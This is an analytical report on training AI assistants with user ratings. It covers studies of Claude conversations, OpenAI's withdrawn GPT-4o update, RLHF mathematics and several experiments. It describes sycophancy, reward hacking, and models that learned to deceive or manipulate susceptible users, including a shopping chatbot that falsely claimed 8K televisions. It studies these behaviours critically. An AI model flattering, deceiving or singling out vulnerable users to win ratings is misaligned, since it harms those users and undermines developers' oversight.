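| Severe potential, December 2025 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
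| Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Typical sign that it was actualized | Conviction about a false belief, or action based on it | Regret about adopting a value from Claude | Regret about an action Claude influenced |
| Conversations with such signs, December 2025 | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
| Approval when there were such signs | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

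So approval was low where users regretted a value judgment or an action, but not where they had come to believe something false. People who had sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude wrote said things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, including some who had ended relationships because of them.

The definitions explain much of this pattern. To count as an actualized distortion of action, a conversation had to show both that the user had acted under Claude's influence and that they regretted it or recognized that the action did not reflect their own judgment. A conversation in which the user was glad to have sent Claude's message would not count. Anthropic therefore goes too far when it writes in its summary that users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. The study shows only that people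 who regret acting on Claude's advice tend to give poor ratings, as one would expect. Sharma and colleagues also attribute the low approval to regret.

The definition for beliefs has the opposite effect. It would include a user who accepted a false claim and thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and someone who writes that will probably click thumbs-up.

The result for value judgments is the least certain. The researchers found no examples in the December conversations, and they had no confirmed example to use when they tested their detection method.

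### Before the consequences

Despite these problems, the study illustrates why the timing of a rating matters. A user can judge the wording of a message as soon as Claude writes it, but may not learn whether sending it was wise until the other person replies.

Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude to write a difficult message to a partner, and 850 immediately click thumbs-up. Of those 850, 200 later regret sending the message, but only 10 return to the conversation and change their rating. Anthropic would see approval fall from 85% to 84%, but it would fall to 65% if all 200 changed their ratings. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that their figures for actualized harm are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell Claude.

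However, the study compares different conversations rather than one person's ratings before and after acting, so it doesn't show people changing their minds. A thumbs-down can also be hard to interpret. If a user returns to complain about a message and clicks thumbs-down after Claude apologizes, they may be rating the original advice or the apology.

Waiting would not necessarily help with false beliefs either. A bad message may provoke an angry reply within an hour, but someone who wrongly believes that their neighbors are spying on them may never encounter anything that changes their mind, so their approval could last as long as the belief.

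### Other explanations for the high ratings

Conversations with disempowerment potential may also have received higher approval for reasons other than a preference for them. If a user repeatedly questioned Claude's claims, the rating instructions treated this as a sign of independent thinking, so a lack of objections counted towards a rating of disempowerment potential. Users who argue with Claude are probably also less likely to click thumbs-up. Some of the difference in approval could therefore come from the method sorting more contented users into the group with disempowerment potential.

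Another possible cause is that approval and disempowerment potential both rose during the study. Thumbs-ups made up 72.8% of ratings in December 2024 and 83.7% in October 2025. Suppose half the conversations came from an early period with 75% approval and half from a later one with 83%, and disempowerment potential appeared in 2% of the early conversations and 6% of the later ones. Conversations with such potential would then have 81% approval, compared with 79% overall, even if users in each period rated them no higher than other conversations. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across topics, but their main comparison combines all the months. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this problem.

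They also report that in months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, more of those conversations had disempowerment potential (r = .92). They note that this doesn't show that users preferred such conversations. Two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other.

Users who rate conversations may not be typical either, and they may be most likely to do so when a conversation has gone especially well or badly. As Claude got better at routine tasks, people may have had less reason to rate those conversations, so personal ones may have become a larger share of those rated.

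Errors in the labels matter too. One person rated 50 conversations to check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings. Claude gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and so into the group with higher approval. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference in approval, but systematic errors could create one, for example if Claude interpreted a user's enthusiastic thanks as a sign of dependence.

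Finally, users may simply have liked getting what they asked for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting desire to defer to an assistant. Someone who would rather not make every decision alone can approve of being told what to do without misjudging their own values.

### What a reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies would favor disempowering ones. They used 360 invented conversations, chosen because they were likely to elicit disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They took larger and larger groups of these replies and selected the one the reward model scored highest in each group. If the reward model had favored disempowering replies, they should have become more common among the selected replies as the groups grew.

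The share of these replies barely changed. The reward model did not show the preference that the thumbs-up ratings had suggested, but it did not steer Claude away from these replies either.

Some of these replies were mild. In one example, a tired user with a report due says they haven't eaten and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop working and eat immediately. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' grader classified the first reply as disempowering, and the reward model scored it higher, at 0.84 compared with −0.14 for the second. Being told to eat seems unlikely to override this person's values. The researchers also found that the grader sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently just because one included a phrase such as "you know best".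 A preference for replies labeled disempowering may therefore be partly a preference for directness.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience is more direct evidence of what can happen when ratings affect training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. By April 27, it could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

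OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and calls the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, adds that besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

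OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, which measure things such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The first account describes thumbs-up data as a normal part of training, so its use as a separate signal was apparently the new element.

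Besides adding the thumbs-up signal, the update changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that the combination made the model sycophantic. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so we can't tell whether the model would have become sycophantic without the thumbs-up signal.

### Why the warning signs did not stop the release

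Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had spent a long time talking to the model, said it felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

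OpenAI released the model because the users liked it, even though the testers were uneasy about it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI also judged the trial by choices between pairs of answers and by how much people used the model. If training on thumbs-up ratings had made the model more agreeable at the expense of accuracy or good advice, the same kind of ratings could make the change look like an improvement in the trial.

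The testers had a different basis for judging, because they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and could compare the model's behavior with it. But one correct warning doesn't show that their impressions are reliable, and OpenAI does not report how often they had raised false alarms.

Users also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals it was monitoring over the weekend when it realized something was wrong, but it doesn't say whether thumbs-up ratings fell or people complained in other ways. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written complaint can explain that a model praises everything. The release also exposed the model to many more situations than the trial had, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. People who liked the first few compliments may also have tired of them after a few days.

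### After the withdrawal

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial users liked the model. It planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model and comment on it before release. It also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

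Long-term satisfaction may not show whether people approve of a model for good reasons, though. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, some devoted users protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold and not on the same wavelength as GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2026), about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day.

That complaint is closer than a thumbs-up to a judgment of shared values, and some of these people had presumably used GPT-4o for a long time. But they were using a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn, so their loyalty doesn't show that they liked GPT-4o's worst behavior. They were also the users most likely to praise GPT-4o, since those who had tired of it could switch to another model.

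### Observed ratings and ratings used in training

Sharma and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of rated Claude conversations, but they did not train an assistant on the ratings, so their study can't show how such training would change its behavior. OpenAI did train a ChatGPT model partly on ratings, but it changed other things at the same time and published no figures. In both cases, the company was studying its own product.

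OpenAI could find out how much the ratings contributed by training two versions of the same update, one with the thumbs-up signal and one without, and comparing them on sycophancy tests that don't use thumbs-up ratings. If only the version trained with the signal became more sycophantic, the ratings would be responsible, though perhaps only in combination with the other changes. If both did, OpenAI would have to look for another cause.

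## What happens when user ratings become the training signal

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, but the update also included several other changes, so the episode can't show the effect of the ratings alone. Researchers have worked out part of that effect mathematically and tested other parts by examining preference data and training models on user feedback.

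### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. If s(y) is the score of response y, the probability that a rater chooses y over another response y′ is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(y) − s(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Arena uses the same formula in different units.

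The formula does not account for why a rater chose a response. The response may have acted on what the rater cares about or only seemed to. The score therefore combines perceived value alignment with accuracy, length, tone and anything else that sways raters. If two responses are otherwise equally good and, 60% of the time, raters choose the one that makes them feel understood, that feeling adds ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, to that response's score.

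When developers then train the assistant on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this step. Ideally, training would multiply the original probability of each response by e^(βs), where s is the response's score, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The harder the developer pushes for higher scores, the larger β is.

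This step can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into an assistant that usually agrees. In a hypothetical case, the original model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.41 points higher than corrections. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5, and the assistant agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, they rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and it agrees 65% of the time. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise that to about 7%.

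Shapira and colleagues prove that when training shifts a model slightly toward higher-scoring responses, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones, so agreement can score lower on average even if most raters favor it in most comparisons. For example, if raters favored agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs of responses out of ten and correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, corrections would score higher on average. When training shifts the model further, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

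To see how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new responses to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common as the number of responses grew, while on the remaining questions it became less common. An average over all the questions would have shown that the reward models penalized sycophancy more often than they rewarded it, but concealed the large minority of questions on which they rewarded it.

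### A toy model of selection

As with a warm manner, how much harm this does depends on whether agreeableness goes with good behavior. Let B be how well a response acts on the user's values and A how agreeable it is, each measured in standard deviations from the average response. The user's rating depends on both, with slightly more weight on agreeableness:

R = 0.6B + 0.8A

Both quantities follow bell curves, and r is the correlation between them. A developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest rating. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the average change in B is

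1.77 × (0.6 + 0.8r) / √(1 + 0.96r)

The fraction is the correlation between the rating and B.

| Correlation between B and A | Correlation between rating and B | Change in B | Change in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | +1.06 | +1.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | +0.49 | +1.22 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 | +1.17 |
| −0.9 | −0.33 | −0.57 | +1.25 |

Selecting by rating improves behavior unless agreeableness and behavior are strongly negatively correlated (r below −0.75), in which case it makes behavior worse. Ratings and agreeableness rise in every row, so a developer who looks only at ratings can't tell which row applies.

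The correlation between how agreeable a response is and how good it is probably differs between requests. An agreeable response and a good one may be much the same when someone wants a cover letter, but they conflict almost completely when someone who cares about the truth is wrong about a fact. Training on ratings pooled across requests could therefore improve an assistant in most conversations but make it worse when the user needs to hear something unwelcome.

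The toy model is also unrealistic because the direction of the change depends only on r. If choosing the best of 16 responses improves behavior in the model, choosing the best of a thousand improves it more. In real training, behavior can improve at first and then get worse.

### When a good proxy stops working

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a measure a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the real goal across the behavior of some original system. They define reward hacking as what occurs when a system trained to raise the proxy does worse on the real goal than the original system did.

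In one of their examples, a few simulated self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. This is a sensible proxy for ordinary driving, because faster traffic gets people home sooner. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which sped up the highway traffic while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation between speed and journey time in ordinary driving couldn't show what would happen if they did.

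The researchers found the same pattern in a language model. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one to represent true quality. The original model's true score was 16.37. Training on the proxy alone reduced it to 9.16. Training with a penalty for departing from the original model's responses raised it slightly, to 16.81 with the usual penalty and 16.94 with the one they propose. Because the "true" score also came from a reward model, these figures measure how the two scores diverge, not how well either reflects what people value.

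Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that shows why distance from the original model matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the real goal, and let D measure how far the trained model's responses differ from the original ones (it is 0 if they are the same). With gains measured in standard deviations of the original responses,

gain in the real goal ≥ (gain in the proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × D)) / ρ

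In the second row of the toy model, ρ is 0.28. Keeping the better of two responses raises the rating by 0.56. This is more than the square root, which is 0.55, so behavior can't get worse on average. Keeping the best of four raises the rating by 1.03, but the square root is then 1.09, so the correlation alone no longer guarantees this. Behavior still improves in the toy model because its straight-line relationship holds everywhere.

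The argument applies to perceived alignment. Among ordinary responses, the ones that make people feel understood may well be the ones that take account of what they said. But a developer can't use a correlation measured on those responses to predict how an assistant will behave if it is trained to make people feel more understood than any of them did.

### What preference data reward

Whether training encourages sycophancy depends partly on which responses raters prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. Many later explanations of sycophancy start from this result.

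Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often the right response. They sampled three datasets of human choices and had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, contains votes by visitors to the site. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and aims to cover diverse values.

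The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred minus the share in which the less agreeable one was preferred.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
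| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the responses differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% figure is close to the 60% in the example above, but it partly reflects raters correctly preferring responses that agreed with valid claims. These data give little evidence that people generally reward flattery.

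The last row, where users made invalid moral claims, is more worrying. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement (+23.4), but Community Alignment annotators did not (−2.3). The researchers reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons. With only slightly more than 100, the margin of error would exceed 10 points, so the −2.3 may reflect no preference, while the +23.4 would still be clearly positive.

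Arena voters usually judge answers to their own questions, which may explain the difference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such votes produces more sycophancy than training on votes by people who didn't write the question, because a rater who wrote it is more likely to share the mistake in it. But the datasets differ in many other ways. For example, the two responses in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won because its model was better. The gap also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

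If most users in a dataset are right, raters who reward agreement with them are rewarding accuracy, but a reward model trained on those ratings may learn to favor agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Learning the value or the surface feature

The teacher in the first section had refused several thesis extensions, and the assistant inferred too simple a rule from those refusals. The same problem arises whenever a reward model learns from a choice, because more than one difference between the responses could explain why one was chosen.

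In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn the values behind a person's choices or other features that happen to accompany them. In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to practice family medicine. An assistant could learn to recommend doctors who explain things well or doctors in family medicine, but only the first would serve the patient's values.

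In the test, each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by one person. The chosen option always had both a particular value and a particular superficial feature, such as harm avoidance and formal language. The model then predicted the person's next choice, in which one option had the value and the other had the feature. Only 30% of the nine models' predictions favored the option with the value, when guessing would give 50%. More examples made no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

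The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so neither prediction is strictly wrong. The result shows a bias toward superficial features, not a failure to draw a conclusion the evidence required. We also don't know how people would do on this task. People in a related check knew in advance which value the person choosing preferred, and models also did well when given that information. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and they read the choices in a prompt instead of being trained on them.

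Still, the test identifies a problem that more ratings of the same kind can't fix. If the responses that act on users' values are always the friendly ones in a dataset, a million choices can't separate the two qualities any better than forty can. Developers need some pairs in which the blunt response serves the user better and some in which the friendly one does.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried user ratings as a training signal in a real product, the Meta AI chatbot. Users could attach a heart to any message and did so for about 0.1% of them. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at .95 with changes in how often users gave them.

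They then trained three versions of a chatbot, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying only the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

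Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained chatbots said warm goodbyes even when there had been no pleasant conversation. One responded to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the version with the largest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

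Users did give more hearts, so the reward model had correctly predicted what they would reward. But hearts didn't reliably reflect what users needed. The researchers found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, so the drop in helpfulness doesn't prove that the two conflict. They attribute the drop to hearts taking up part of a limited training effort. Also, the helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on the choices of expert annotators.

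A heart resembles a judgment of shared values even less than a thumbs-up does. The trained chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The study did not measure whether any version acted on its users' values.

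Williams and Carroll (2024) looked for worse effects in earlier experiments, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the manipulation. Because the feedback was simulated, the study shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does in real products.

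Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human preferences made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, without making more of their answers correct. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the experiments that made reward hacking much more likely. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

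### Rating after the consequences

The study of regret in Claude conversations suggested that people rate advice differently once they know its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this to training by delaying ratings until the results are known. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and that the assistant can influence this prediction. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising false hopes.

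In the main test, a chatbot helped customers choose products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customers couldn't. A language model played the customers and rated the chatbot, either right after the conversation or after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to lie. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had it when none did. The chatbot trained on delayed ratings told the customer that none of them had it.

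The researchers then gave 200 people a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had them use one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. For actual benefit, people who bought nothing scored 0, those who bought an unsuitable product scored −1, and those who bought a suitable one scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

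| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one had often misled them. Users of the chatbot trained on delayed ratings tended to rate it higher when it had helped them more, but the researchers found no significant relationship between ratings and benefit among users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. So training on immediate ratings made the chatbot worse and may also have made people's ratings less informative about it.

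The method worked well here partly because the researchers had assigned the requirement, so nobody had to work out what they valued. It was also quick and easy to check whether a television had 8K resolution, whereas someone who ends a friendship on an assistant's advice may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes instead of waiting for them, and they leave the conversation out of the simulation so that the chatbot can't influence it by sounding convincing. The simulation can still be inaccurate. It also requires knowing which outcomes matter to the person, which is part of what the ratings were supposed to measure.

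### Changing who rates and what counts

Developers could also change the raters or their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using more representative groups of raters, partly because there was little preference for unjustified agreement in Community Alignment. Nobody has shown that the instructions or the choice of raters caused that result. A direct test would show people the same pairs of responses but vary the instructions, for example by asking some to choose the response they like better and others to choose the one that would help the user most after a week's reflection. It should include both people who wrote the requests and people who didn't. Outside raters are less likely to share a user's mistaken belief, but they also know less about the user's values.

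Checking whether users' claims are true helps with a narrower problem. A developer could balance the data to include enough cases in which the user is wrong, or subtract points from responses that agree with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. In the earlier example, it is 0.41 points, equal to the advantage that agreement had. With that penalty, the assistant would agree with the mistaken belief 20% of the time, as the original model did. The penalty therefore keeps training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove what was already there.

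The penalty requires a reliable way to recognize both false claims and agreement with them. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a claim about how to treat a friend. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched people's judgments about 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate. But a model trained against an automatic grader may learn to exploit the remaining errors, for instance by implying agreement through what it leaves out. Claims that rest on someone's values may have no independent answer to check against.

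Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values selected as likely to encourage sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small model on these instructions and another on instructions that favored the opposite value. On average, models trained to favor the selected values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favor their opposites. The difference is modest, but the rate was higher with the selected value than with its opposite in all 20 pairs. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the rate was higher for some values and lower for others.

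### Using the alignment scale as a reward

Hegemann and colleagues suggest two ways to turn the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which asks users directly about shared values, into a training signal. Users could fill in the six-item version after a conversation, and a reward model could learn to predict their answers. Alternatively, an AI grader could read the conversation and answer for the user. The second way is cheaper, but nobody knows whether the grader's answers would match the user's. They might not, since in the month-long study with Day, the AI often misjudged how participants would answer a questionnaire about their values.

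Hegemann and colleagues warn that training on the scale could teach a system to seem understanding without understanding users any better. The items on value understanding seem especially vulnerable, because an assistant could persuade people that it "can put itself in my shoes" by repeating their concerns warmly, without changing what it does. A warm manner alone is less likely to prevent the complaints on the other half of the scale, because they concern actions and results. But users can report only the results they know about.

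The researchers therefore recommend pairing the scale with measures of behavior that don't depend on the user's impression. The toy model suggests that even an imperfect measure could help a lot. In its worst row, where r is −0.9, choosing the highest-rated of 16 responses lowers B by 0.57. If the developer adds 0.4 times an accurate measure of B to the rating before choosing, B rises by 1.11 instead. If the measure's random error varies as much as B does, B rises by 0.82. The measure helps this much because the rating was so weakly related to B. Errors that favor agreeable responses would do more damage than random ones, and if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the measure would be useless as a guide to its behavior elsewhere.

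How a developer combines the two signals also matters. With a weighted sum, an assistant can make up for bad conduct by seeming more understanding. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, counting hearts only for responses that are already helpful enough. A developer could treat the alignment scale the same way, giving no credit for a high score if the assistant had, for example, misreported what it did.

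Hegemann and colleagues also advise checking the scale again after training. One way would be to repeat the comparison between the careful and the risky car, but with two versions of a trained assistant that make different choices. If both versions now scored high and the gap between them had shrunk, training would have raised the scores but made them less informative.

### What only users can tell a developer

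Despite these problems, developers still have reason to ask users for their opinions. No test can establish whether a particular person would pay more to save time, or how grave an emergency has to be before a teacher bends a rule. A developer who trains only on tests and written rules has to guess, and the guess is likely to reflect the developer's own values or those of an average user. Han and colleagues make a similar case for using hearts, arguing that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and that ordinary users often want something else.

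Ratings are least reliable where users can't see the relevant facts, such as whether a claim is true or what an agent did to another team's files. Tests and logs can reveal many of these facts. Ratings are more informative about whether users got what they wanted, once they have seen and lived with the result. For example, a user can be the best available judge of whether an assistant booked the right sort of trip, even if they are a poor judge of its honesty.

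Pooling ratings loses some of this information. If half of an assistant's users prefer the cheaper flight and half the faster one, the two options get equal scores, and the assistant learns nothing about what any one user wants. To act on each person's values, it needs to know something about that person, which brings back the problem of unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user that invited such agreement. The profile made it 7 percentage points more common on average. A profile of someone else made little difference.

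The effect varied widely. It was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, although some of the Claude models agreed inappropriately so rarely that even a large relative increase would have been only a fraction of a point. These models almost never endorsed a person's mistakes, even after reading a profile of that person's views. The experiment did not test whether they also used the profile to make the choices the person would have wanted.
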